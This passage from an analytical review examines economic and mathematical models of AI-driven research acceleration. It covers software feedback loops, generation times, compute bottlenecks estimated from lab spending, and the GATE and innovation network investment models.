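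### Years of progress in a year

Davidson and Houlden assume that better software has supplied half of recent AI progress and that software, by their measure, has been doubling every three months. An eightfold speed-up shortens that to 11 days. They report their results in years of total AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace, so three years of total progress, about the time from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, requires six years of software progress if it comes from software alone.

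| Total AI progress | Chance it fits into one year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The feedback loop has surprisingly little effect on the one-year figures. If software progress kept its initial speed for a year, with no acceleration and no limit, three years of total progress would need a speed-up above 6, and ten years would need one above 20. Under the assumed range of 2 to 32, the chances are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the simulation's results, because runs that speed up roughly cancel those that slow down. The loop does matter for the four-month figures, where a constant pace would give a 21% chance of three years of progress and no chance of ten.

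The one-year forecast therefore depends mainly on surveys and judgements about the initial speed-up, so better estimates of r would improve it less than one might expect. The chance of an extreme burst of progress depends on r and on how distant the limits to progress are.

Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI takes over research gradually during the five years before full automation. This version starts earlier, so they raise the median α·r to 1.7 and move the limits 3 orders of magnitude further away. They say their conclusions still hold, but the probability of the more extreme outcome, ten years of progress in one year, nearly doubles to 32%.

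### Tenfold in 17 months

Chan and colleagues forecast a tenfold pace within a year and a half using a simpler calculation, which leaves out limits and assumes no jump in speed when automation is complete. Their averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long (1/1.31).

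For the pace to rise tenfold, software has to double log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, a year of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when the ninth doubling takes only 16 days and the formula reaches infinity less than two months later.

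The same sum can be done with r at or below 1. The table uses the fitted exponents for chess and the bottom of the interval for computer vision, where r is 0.73.

| Case | λ | β | Each doubling compared with the last | Gain in the first year | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three AI fields | 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 13-fold | 17 months |
| r exactly 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 100% | 6.3-fold | 3.4 years |
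| Chess | 0.39 | 0.48 | 106% | 5.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| Low end for computer vision | 1.40 | 1.92 | 143% | 4.4-fold | 21 years |

With r below 1, the pace of software progress never rises tenfold. In the low computer-vision case, it halves in a little over ten months. Yet first-year gains differ only by a factor of three, and published measurements of software progress disagree by about as much, so an observer could be a year into an explosion and still be unsure whether it was happening.

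### The time between rounds

All these equations assume that each new idea makes the AI researchers better immediately. In practice, they get better when a new model arrives. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement. He proves the point made by Davidson's reviewer, that progress can't accelerate without limit unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in finite time.

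An infinite number of rounds can fit into a finite period only if the rounds shorten fast enough. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take two years in total, but the total for rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit.

Nobody expects software to improve infinitely, so the practical question is how much a delay slows progress. With the exponents of Chan and colleagues, if a better generation of AI researchers arrives only every three months, software improves about 18-fold in 18 months, compared with 1,900-fold in the continuous version. Progress reaches the tenfold pace after about 27 months instead of 17. A three-month delay is realistic, since Chan and colleagues note that leading training runs can last that long or longer.

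The usual reply is that companies would use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Eth and Davidson suggest that with a 30-fold gain, a company could cut a training run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson found that retraining doesn't stop the acceleration, but makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and twice as long if it lasts 30.

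Retraining has much less effect in the later model. Davidson and Houlden assume that training time must halve whenever the pace of progress doubles, which uses up one doubling of software. A doubling of pace that would otherwise take five doublings of software therefore takes six. This changes their probabilities by at most two percentage points, but they treat the initial training time as already included in the speed-up. The research note, which starts with long training runs, seems a better guide to the early months.

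Ord doubts that companies can keep cutting the generation time. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software tools around the model, in seconds. But those tools are a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and Ord expects gains from them to run out quickly if the model doesn't change. He thinks growth could plausibly climb from a human-speed exponential to a much faster machine-speed one, stay there for a while and then level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats the generation time as a separate parameter, alongside the gain from AI research and the rising difficulty of further improvement.

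His paper also weakens the case for treating r > 1 as a test. That threshold applies to a power law. For other equations, whether growth explodes depends on the returns at every future level of capability, so a measurement over a limited range is only partial evidence. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He is still concerned about the outcome, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

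The need for new training data could also cause delays. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* concedes that AI above human level will have to produce better data than any that exists, which will slow the explosion. It predicts that reinforcement learning, where a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, will keep progress going. This is more plausible for coding, where a computer can check the answer, than for biology.

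### A law fitted at walking pace

Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested these models against growth of a few percent a year. Growth in an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. With Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume would raise the pace of research about 14,000-fold, and the first doubling would take 14 minutes instead of 4.5 months. This is implausible, and Chan and colleagues avoid it only by starting from today's pace.

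Eth and Davidson defend the law with evidence from other industries. The costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production, over several decades and several orders of magnitude. Eth and Davidson admit that the law is still one of the likelier sources of serious error. The industrial record is good evidence that progress depends on accumulated effort. But those industries accumulated that effort over decades, so their history can't show what happens when the same effort arrives in a few weeks.

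Trammell's version of the law adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen at once. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of a robot factory that tries to double its productivity in ten minutes. Some steps must wait for others, no matter how many engineers join.

In Trammell's model, the ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. If these tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs but is slower. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is then necessary but not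 sufficient for an explosion on fixed inputs.

New copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. Trammell therefore expects a large one-off rise in the ceiling when AI researchers replace people. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which limits what a million of them can add. It is unknown how large the rise would be or how fast the ceiling would go up afterwards. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much each team achieves in a fixed time. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would help separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

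## Whether compute limits the loop: the Whitfill and Wu estimates

Even a million well-coordinated AI researchers would need chips to test their ideas. In a software-only explosion, the supply of AI labour keeps growing while compute for experiments stays fixed. Progress can keep accelerating if labour can replace compute, for example by designing experiments so well that fewer are needed. Otherwise, the extra researchers end up waiting for results. Whitfill and Wu were the first to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, for leading AI companies, and their two estimates were 2.58 and roughly zero.

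### What fixed compute does to research effort

Whitfill and Wu keep the usual law of motion but build research effort R from labour L and experimental compute C:

R = [α · L^ρ + (1−α) · C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

At σ = 1 this becomes Davidson and Houlden's formula, with α as labour's share of the work. Labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI researchers the company's chips can run, and the second number grows in proportion to software efficiency. With all compute fixed, there are three cases:

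- If σ is above 1, growth accelerates when r is above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, growth accelerates when α·r is above 1.
- If σ is below 1, R has a ceiling, and growth keeps accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI labour.

A ceiling matters less if it is very high. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, calculates that with α = 0.5 and a σ of about 0.7, software progress could reach at most about six times its current pace. Economists have estimated a σ of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. The table extends this calculation and adds the effect of 900 times as much labour, the increase Davidson and Houlden assumed for full automation.

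| σ | Origin of the value | Research effort, labour ×900 | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | Whitfill and Wu, second version | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.71 | US manufacturing | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | low end of Forethought's preferred range | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | Davidson and Houlden | 30 | none |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, first version | 300 | none |

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates therefore imply very different takeoffs. If the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, an explosion depends on whether r exceeds 1, and most central estimates of r for AI software are above 1. If the elasticity is near zero, even perfect AI researchers would add almost nothing to progress until the company bought more chips.

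### Reading σ from what labs buy

No lab has ever had 900 times its usual staff, so Whitfill and Wu infer σ from purchases. Let w be the cost of employing a researcher and p the price of a unit of compute. A lab that wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost will adjust its mix until the last dollar spent on staff adds as much as the last dollar spent on compute. Solving for that mix gives

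ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant.

So σ is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute.

Suppose a lab spends equal amounts on staff and compute, and the price of compute then falls by 90% while wages stay the same. If σ is 1, compute per researcher rises tenfold and the budget is still split evenly. If σ is 0.5, compute per researcher rises only 3.2-fold and compute's share of the budget falls to 24%. If σ is 2, compute per researcher rises 100-fold and compute takes 91% of the budget.

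This first version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the leading models. Researchers may instead need experiments that grow with those models, because a trick that works in a small network can fail in a large one. Whitfill and Wu's second version therefore replaces C with the number of near-frontier experiments the lab can run, E = x · C/T. Here T is the compute it uses for training, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. Each experiment now costs p · T/x, and the equation becomes

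ln(C/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln T + constant.

Now suppose that in the same lab, compute per researcher and the size of training runs both rose 100-fold. The first equation gives a σ of 2, because a tenfold change in relative prices led to a 100-fold change in compute per researcher. The second equation uses the price of an experiment, which rose tenfold because each experiment uses 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price. The lab still runs as many experiments per researcher as before, so this equation gives a σ of zero.

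Similarly, in the real data, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Labs meanwhile shifted their spending towards compute. They should do this in response to cheaper compute if it can easily replace labour, but also in response to more expensive experiments if nothing can replace near-frontier experiments.

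### Four companies

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu report 27 yearly observations, although the years they list add up to 25. They had to reconstruct most of the numbers:

- **Headcount** comes from PitchBook, a business database, and includes sales and office staff. This does no harm if researchers have always been the same fraction of employees.
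- **Wages** come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- **The price of compute** is the rental price of the chips each company probably used that year, divided by their speed.
- **Training compute** is the total for the models each company released that year, as estimated by Epoch AI. In a year without a major model, they repeat the previous year's figure.
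- **Research compute** is always a third of training compute. The ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

The table gives Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ. The standard errors in brackets include their guesses about how inaccurate the data are, except in the last row.

| Sample or method | Observations | First version (compute) | Second version (frontier experiments) |
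|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Using only wage differences due to local pay levels | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate of −0.10 differs from zero by much less than its margin of error. Something else, such as researchers becoming more productive, could have raised both their pay and their use of compute. The last row addresses this by using local pay for skilled workers, which affects what a lab must offer but should have no direct effect on how it does research.

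Whitfill and Wu call the results of all these checks qualitatively similar. That is fair for the second version, but the first is less stable. Its estimate from 2020 onwards is within one standard error of 1, and changing how they calculate compute prices takes it below 1. A σ of 0.89 still implies a high ceiling, more than 300 times the current research effort if α is 0.5, but it is not evidence that labour can replace compute without limit.

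They also argue against the first version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of σ, but the estimate falls sharply. The argument would be more convincing if they had measured research compute separately. In their data it is always a third of training compute, so holding training compute fixed also fixes research compute, and only headcount can respond to prices. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed much, since they have in effect assumed a constant number of frontier experiments.

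### How labs divide their compute

Newer data show that the ratio of one third was probably far off. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's 2024 compute budget from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research spending amortized over several years. It guessed that the period was two years, which makes research $2 billion and the total $5 billion. Epoch AI combined the two categories because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. It separately estimated that training the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million.

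Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their research spending when they went public. The last column is calculated from the shares.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
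| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

The error ranges are wide. For example, almost half of MiniMax's final training cost comes from a single video model, estimated at $5 million to $51 million. The figures also measure dollars, and experiments use chips less efficiently than long training runs do, so the ratio of other R&D compute to final training compute would be lower in FLOP. Even so, other R&D compute seems to be several times as large as final training compute, whereas Whitfill and Wu assumed it was a third as large.

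If the ratio had always been wrong by the same factor, their estimates of σ would be unaffected, because the error would change only the constant. A changing ratio is a more serious problem. Forethought argues that over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If they also outgrew the research compute of individual labs, then research compute rose more slowly than in Whitfill and Wu's data, and the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

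The spending shares alone are not enough to estimate σ. They show that labs value exploration, but the remaining 80% to 90% of the budget also pays for generating training data and for models that a company never releases. The shares also don't show how large the experiments are. A thousand small tests can cost as much as one near-frontier run, and the dispute is about which of them researchers need.

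### Ways around the bottleneck

One way around this limit is to learn more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a constant x, however large, does not affect whether an explosion happens. An x that keeps rising because AI researchers get better at predicting large runs from small ones would help. Chan and colleagues regard whether x can keep rising in this way as the unresolved question. They accept that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier runs, but point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales. The transformer gives some support to both sides because its advantage grew with scale. A single small test would have undervalued it, but Gundlach and colleagues could detect the trend with a series of small models.

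Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs to R double. Research effort is then proportional to A for any value of σ, and an explosion again depends on whether r exceeds 1. Forethought thinks this undermines the original objection, which assumed that an essential input was fixed.

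Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms improve final training runs as much as experiments, so the frontier advances and the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run stays the same. A lab could avoid this by delaying larger models and using the efficiency gains to run more experiments at the current scale. Until it resumed scaling, it would get more AI researchers but not smarter ones.

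Forethought also argues that if training runs grew faster than the world's compute, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must have fallen, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This counts against a σ close to zero, but less than it first appears, because a leading lab could have kept its own number of experiments steady by expanding its total compute as fast as its largest run, and leading labs may account for most of the progress that matters.

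Forethought also doubts estimates from other industries, because they measure the effect of adding workers, not the effect of making workers smarter or faster. It cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one, rather than of median ability. Their median answer was six times as fast. If that is anywhere near right, σ can't be close to zero, because if it were, better researchers would be useless without more compute. But the eight were guessing about a situation none of them has seen.

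Forethought settles on a σ between 0.83 and 1, which implies that bottlenecks would hardly matter at first but could be severe after AI labour had grown by five orders of magnitude. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year without new hardware. It chose this range of σ mainly because it judged a maximum speed-up below about 30 implausible. The range seems a reasonable compromise, but it is based on no more data than the estimates it replaces.

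### Experiments on researchers

More careful analysis of four companies' past data can't provide much more evidence. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues describe three possible designs. The best would randomise both the staff and the compute budget of each team, whereas Ho and Whitfill had proposed varying only the compute budget. That is expensive, so a cheaper design would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

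The survey would probably detect a σ near zero, because managers would then say that adding researchers alone is useless, but higher values would be hard to tell apart. With α = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5, by 41% if σ is 1 and by 47% if σ is 2.58, and managers can't judge progress precisely enough to distinguish these. With a hundred times as much labour, research effort would rise by a factor of 2, 10 or 35 for the same values of σ, and even a crude experiment could detect those differences. Only AI labour makes a test of that size affordable, and the results would apply directly to the case that matters.

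Labs are already producing a less controlled version of this evidence. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. As software improves, AI labour gets cheaper relative to a fixed-size experiment on the same chips. Labs should then keep moving chips from experiments to AI researchers if σ is above 1, but eventually move them back if it is below 1. OpenAI's shift is consistent with a σ above 1, but it started from a very small share when coding models were only just becoming useful, so it is weak evidence about σ so far. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which would show whether the shift continues.

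## Letting investment respond: GATE and the innovation network model

If compute limits research, progress depends on how many chips companies can pay for. Davidson's 2023 model mostly assumes growth rates for that spending, and the software-only models hold the stock of chips fixed. Two later models let investment depend on what AI produces: Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) and the innovation network model in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In both, AI raises output by taking over work, and the extra output funds more chips and research.

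### A planner instead of a spending path

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) puts the world economy under one imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, chip research and software research. The planner also divides compute between training larger models and running existing ones.

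The planner wants to make the total value of consumption over time as large as possible. Next year's value counts about 5% less than this year's, and a person who consumes c gets

value = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η), with η = 1.45.

With this η, an extra dollar is worth 1/28 as much to someone ten times as rich. Investing means people consume less now so that much richer people can consume more later, so the planner invests only when the returns are very large. In the default version, the planner also knows exactly how AI will develop.

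Rapid investment is expensive because factories and their suppliers can't expand overnight. Suppose the planner adds new chips equal to z times the existing stock of compute within a year. With GATE's default settings, each chip then costs

[(1 + 2z)^4 − 1] / (8z)

times its normal price.

| Compute added in a year, as a share of the stock | Price compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
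| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |
| 300% | 100 |

The time scale in this formula comes from chip factories, which take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build, but the exponent of 4 is a judgement and looks much too high. The world's stock of AI compute has been tripling every year, so buyers have been adding at least 200% annually, and they have paid far less than 39 times the normal price. During these years AI chips could take factory space from other products. That can't continue forever, so the formula may become more realistic later.

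### The calibration

GATE uses the usual law of motion for both chips and software, with research spending as the input R. The table gives its parameters in common notation.

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ, chips and software | 0.14 | 0.06–1 | 0.4 from chess, times 0.35 |
| β, chips | 0.077 | 0.01–1 | Davidson's r of 5.2 |
| β, software | 0.32 | 0.1–1 | r of about 1.25 across several fields |
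| σ between tasks | 0.61 | 0.17–0.83 | economy-wide estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 |
| Effective compute to automate all tasks | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33–10^41 | Cotra's comparisons with brains |
| Share of the remaining distance over which automation happens | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 | about a decade of compute growth |
| Tasks already automated | 10% | 5–20% | spending on computing, US data on automation |
| Room for better software | 10,000-fold | 50–10^8 | past progress continuing for 4 more OOMs |

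With the factor of 0.35 in the first row, doubling the budget buys only 27% more research effort. The factor lowers the returns on spending from 5.2 to 1.8 for chips and from 1.25 to 0.44 for software. For chips this adjustment is probably a mistake, because Davidson had already measured the 5.2 against research spending.

With λ at 0.14, doubling a research budget speeds up progress by 10%. Software efficiency starts by growing 0.7 log points a year on a budget of $5 billion. To make it grow 100-fold in a year, the planner would have to spend about $3,500 trillion, or 32 times world output, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. GATE therefore leaves out the fast loop that the Forethought papers study. In the model, AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, and Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, accept that this rules out a software intelligence explosion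 as most people picture it.

### From compute to tasks to output

GATE starts in 2025 with a largest training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, 10.8 OOMs short of full automation. AI takes over no new tasks for the first 45% of that distance. After that, each OOM of effective compute adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks takes 5.3 OOMs, compared with 4 in Davidson's central scenario.

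Automation comes sooner when models use more compute at inference. The planner can increase inference compute by a factor of up to 100,000 (5 OOMs), and every 2 OOMs of this replace 1 OOM of training compute. The full increase replaces 2.5 OOMs of training compute, so new automation starts with a training run of about 10^28 FLOP, and full automation takes a run of about 10^34 FLOP.

Even with the best software GATE allows, that last run needs 10^30 FLOP of physical compute. *GATE* cites work finding that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. The model omits this limit and the supply of training data.

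Once AI can do a task, the planner runs "digital workers" on it. Replacing a person takes 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks and 10^24 for the hardest, which is about 32 H100 chips with 2025 software. Digital and human workers are interchangeable on an automated task. But tasks substitute poorly for one another (σ = 0.61), so the work AI can't do should hold back growth.

Limited substitution between tasks restricts how much a given amount of automation raises output, but growth also depends on how quickly automation proceeds. Suppose automated work is plentiful, people move to the remaining tasks, and the automated share rises from 10% to 30%. With labour accounting for 65% of output in GATE and σ = 0.61, output rises to 1.5 times its initial level before any new capital is added. This adds about 4% a year to growth if the change takes ten years, and 23% a year if it takes two.

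### A quarter of world output

Potlogea and Ho report that under GATE's default settings, the optimal AI investment for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. In the model, annual growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated around 50% to 70% of them.

The world pays its workers about $50 trillion a year. If AI could do all that work, having it six months earlier would be worth something like $25 trillion, so it can make sense to invest an enormous amount to get it a little sooner.

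Epoch AI built three optional add-ons to slow the takeoff in the model. One makes research look less profitable than it is, because a company captures only part of the benefit of its discoveries. Another makes the planner unsure how far automation can go, and a third stops workers from changing tasks. Potlogea and Ho cut the apparent returns to research by a factor of ten and gave the planner a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Investment in the first year still came to about 15% of world output. With all three add-ons, growth was 12% a year when 40% of tasks were automated and still became explosive around full automation.

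The research add-on hardly changed investment on its own. This is only partly reassuring, because the add-on does not adjust spending on training. A planner counts the full benefit of a training run to users, but a company counts only what users pay, and competition can push that price down towards the cost of running the model.

GATE's developers don't treat its numbers as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho think it "extremely unlikely" that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, as it does in the model's default run. In the launch announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI recommends the results only as a qualitative description. In the documentation, it warns that the model is complicated enough that the solver sometimes fails to find the best plan, and advises users to check whether a surprising result survives slight changes to the settings.

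The reviewers mostly agreed but stressed different points. Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier takeoff models at showing how money earned by AI pays for new chip factories. The economist Ben Golub worried that GATE keeps σ fixed. AI that does routine work for experts today may later supervise or replace them, and he thought many of the qualitative results might not hold if σ changed over time. He also noted that companies ignore the harms of AI as well as its wider benefits, so real investment could be above the socially best level even if it is far below what the planner would choose.

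Potlogea and Ho say they can't identify the main reason for the gap between the planner's $25 trillion and actual spending. They take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it seems to be at least as good evidence against the model. AI capital spending in 2026 is nearly $1 trillion. That is about five times GATE's starting value of $200 billion for chips, but only about a twenty-fifth of what the planner would have chosen a year earlier. Epoch AI lists calibrating the model against real-world data as work still to do.

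### Loops that help one another

GATE has to be solved numerically, which makes it hard to see why growth takes off. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues instead derive a condition for takeoff. Their model has separate technologies for software, hardware and the rest of the economy, each with its own returns to research. Progress in one can raise research effort in the others, and higher output can finance research in all of them.

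The condition uses a matrix showing how strongly growth in each technology increases growth in the others. Its dominant eigenvalue is the factor by which one pass around the loops multiplies growth, once the sectors have settled into steady proportions. If this eigenvalue is above 1, growth accelerates.

Two sectors are enough to show how this works. Suppose AI does all the cognitive work in software research, and experiments make up the other half of research effort, with σ = 1. The number of AI researchers grows with both software efficiency (g_S) and FLOP per dollar (g_H), but experiments benefit only from FLOP per dollar. Spending on chips and the number of human researchers stay constant. Software research effort then grows by

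0.5 · (g_S + g_H) + 0.5 · g_H = 0.5 · g_S + g_H.

In chip research, AI does only 5% of the work, so effort there grows by 0.05 · (g_S + g_H). Multiplying by returns of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for chips gives the growth this effort can sustain:

| | from software growth | from hardware growth |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| Hardware | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Neither sector could sustain its own growth alone, since 0.625 and 0.26 are both below 1. If software grows by 0.60 log points a year and hardware by 0.20, the resulting research effort can sustain software growth of 0.625 · 0.60 + 1.25 · 0.20 = 0.625 and hardware growth of 0.26 · 0.80 = 0.208. Both rates are 4% higher than before, so the dominant eigenvalue is 1.04 and growth accelerates. Better chips make up for the shortfall in the software loop because they provide both more researchers and more experiments.

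This changes how much the dispute over compute bottlenecks matters. The next table shows the share of chip research AI must do for the two loops together to reach the threshold, using Davidson's returns for chips and then GATE's lower returns.

| Software research | Chip research AI must do, r = 5.2 | With r = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI does all the cognitive work, σ = 1 | 4.4% | 13% |
| AI does all of it, but experiments set the pace (σ near 0) | 8.5% | 24% |
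| Only people do it, with σ = 1 | 12% | 34% |
| Software research effort stops growing | 19% | 55% |

The last row covers the case in which experiments limit the pace of research and must also grow in size with the leading models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Even then, the high returns to chip research can sustain the feedback loop. So a σ near zero would prevent a software-only explosion without ruling out one that includes hardware.

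In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years when AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if AI automates tasks quickly enough. The tasks left to people limit output at any one time, but that limit rises as AI takes over more of them.

The 5% figure is easier to accept than the six-year timeline. In the two-sector example, suppose λ is 0.4 in both sectors and software and hardware initially grow by 0.69 and 0.26 log points a year. Software's growth rate then rises by only about 2% in the first year, and hardware's hardly changes. An explosion within six years requires more than crossing the threshold, such as a much higher λ or returns far above the minimum. Hardware also brings production delays that a software-only loop avoids.

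### Adding the economy

So far spending on chips has been constant. Now let it rise with output, and let AI do a share x of the labour in the economy. If ordinary capital keeps up with output and σ is 1,

growth of output = x · growth of effective compute.

The eigenvalue in the two-sector example rises from 1.04 to 1.12 when x is 5%. Letting AI also do 5% of general research raises it to only 1.15. US productivity data suggest an r of about 0.25 for that kind of research, so automating a little of it raises the eigenvalue much less than automating chip design does.

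The same calculation helps explain GATE, where output funds all research. If output grows by 1% and the planner keeps the same spending shares, chip purchases grow by 1%, FLOP per dollar eventually by 1.82% and software efficiency by 0.44%, so effective compute grows by 3.26%. The loop sustains itself when 3.26 · x exceeds 1, which happens when AI does 31% of the economy's labour. This is close to the automation level at which GATE's growth passes 20%, though the match is partly luck, since the calculation ignores GATE's lower σ and its limits on technology. Without the factor of 0.35, the threshold would be 13%.

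### How long spending can outrun the economy

If AI capital spending keeps growing by 70% a year, it will pass Davidson's cap of 10% of world output within five years and reach GATE's 24% in a little over six. In Epoch AI's launch results, GATE's investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, roughly 50 times the actual level at the time. The model can reach that level immediately because its planner doesn't need to secure loans.

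At some point the share has to stop rising, and from then on spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If output grew by 3% a year and FLOP per dollar by its recent 0.40 log points, the computing power of new chips would grow by 0.43 log points a year, compared with 0.93 if spending kept growing by 70%. Spending could keep growing by 70% a year at a constant share of output only if the economy also grew by 70% a year. By the formula above, with software efficiency growing by 1.1, that would require AI to do about 26% of the world's labour, or more if tasks replace one another less easily than σ = 1 implies.

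Revenue could become a limit much sooner. GATE assumes that 30% of the stock of compute wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If investors also want a 10% return, every dollar of that stock has to earn 40 cents a year before electricity and staff. With spending at $1 trillion and growing by 70% annually, the stock is worth about $1.2 trillion, so AI has to earn about $480 billion a year. After five more years of such growth, it would have to earn $6.8 trillion, or 14% of what the world now pays its workers. (Buildings last longer than chips, so these figures are somewhat high.)

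A forecast that spending will keep rising therefore depends partly on what AI will be able to do. If AI can take over a seventh of the world's paid work by then, and its owners can charge for it, the investment pays off. If those capabilities arrive two or three years late, much of the hardware will be obsolete before it has earned back its cost. NVIDIA's rapid sales growth doesn't show which is more likely, because it reflects how much AI companies spend rather than how much they earn.

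Companies also have to raise the money before they know how far automation can go. In GATE, this uncertainty reduces investment far more than the research add-on does. Real investors can lose confidence for many other reasons, and when the share prices of AI companies fall, new funding gets more expensive even if the technology hasn't changed. Investment that responds to expectations can therefore fall as well as rise. Models with a fixed spending path or a planner who knows the future don't allow for this.

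The supply of chips was still growing quickly in the autumn of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, and the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. But chips also need electricity, and Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on compute.

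How much a slowdown in spending would delay takeoff depends on how fast software efficiency grows. If it grows by 1.1 log points a year, crossing Davidson's gap of 4 OOMs without automation feedback takes 4.5 years when spending grows by 70% a year and six years when spending grows by 3%. If software efficiency grows by only 0.31 log points a year, as Davidson assumed, the same slowdown lengthens the crossing from 7.4 years to more than 12.

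## The AI Futures Project's timelines and takeoff model

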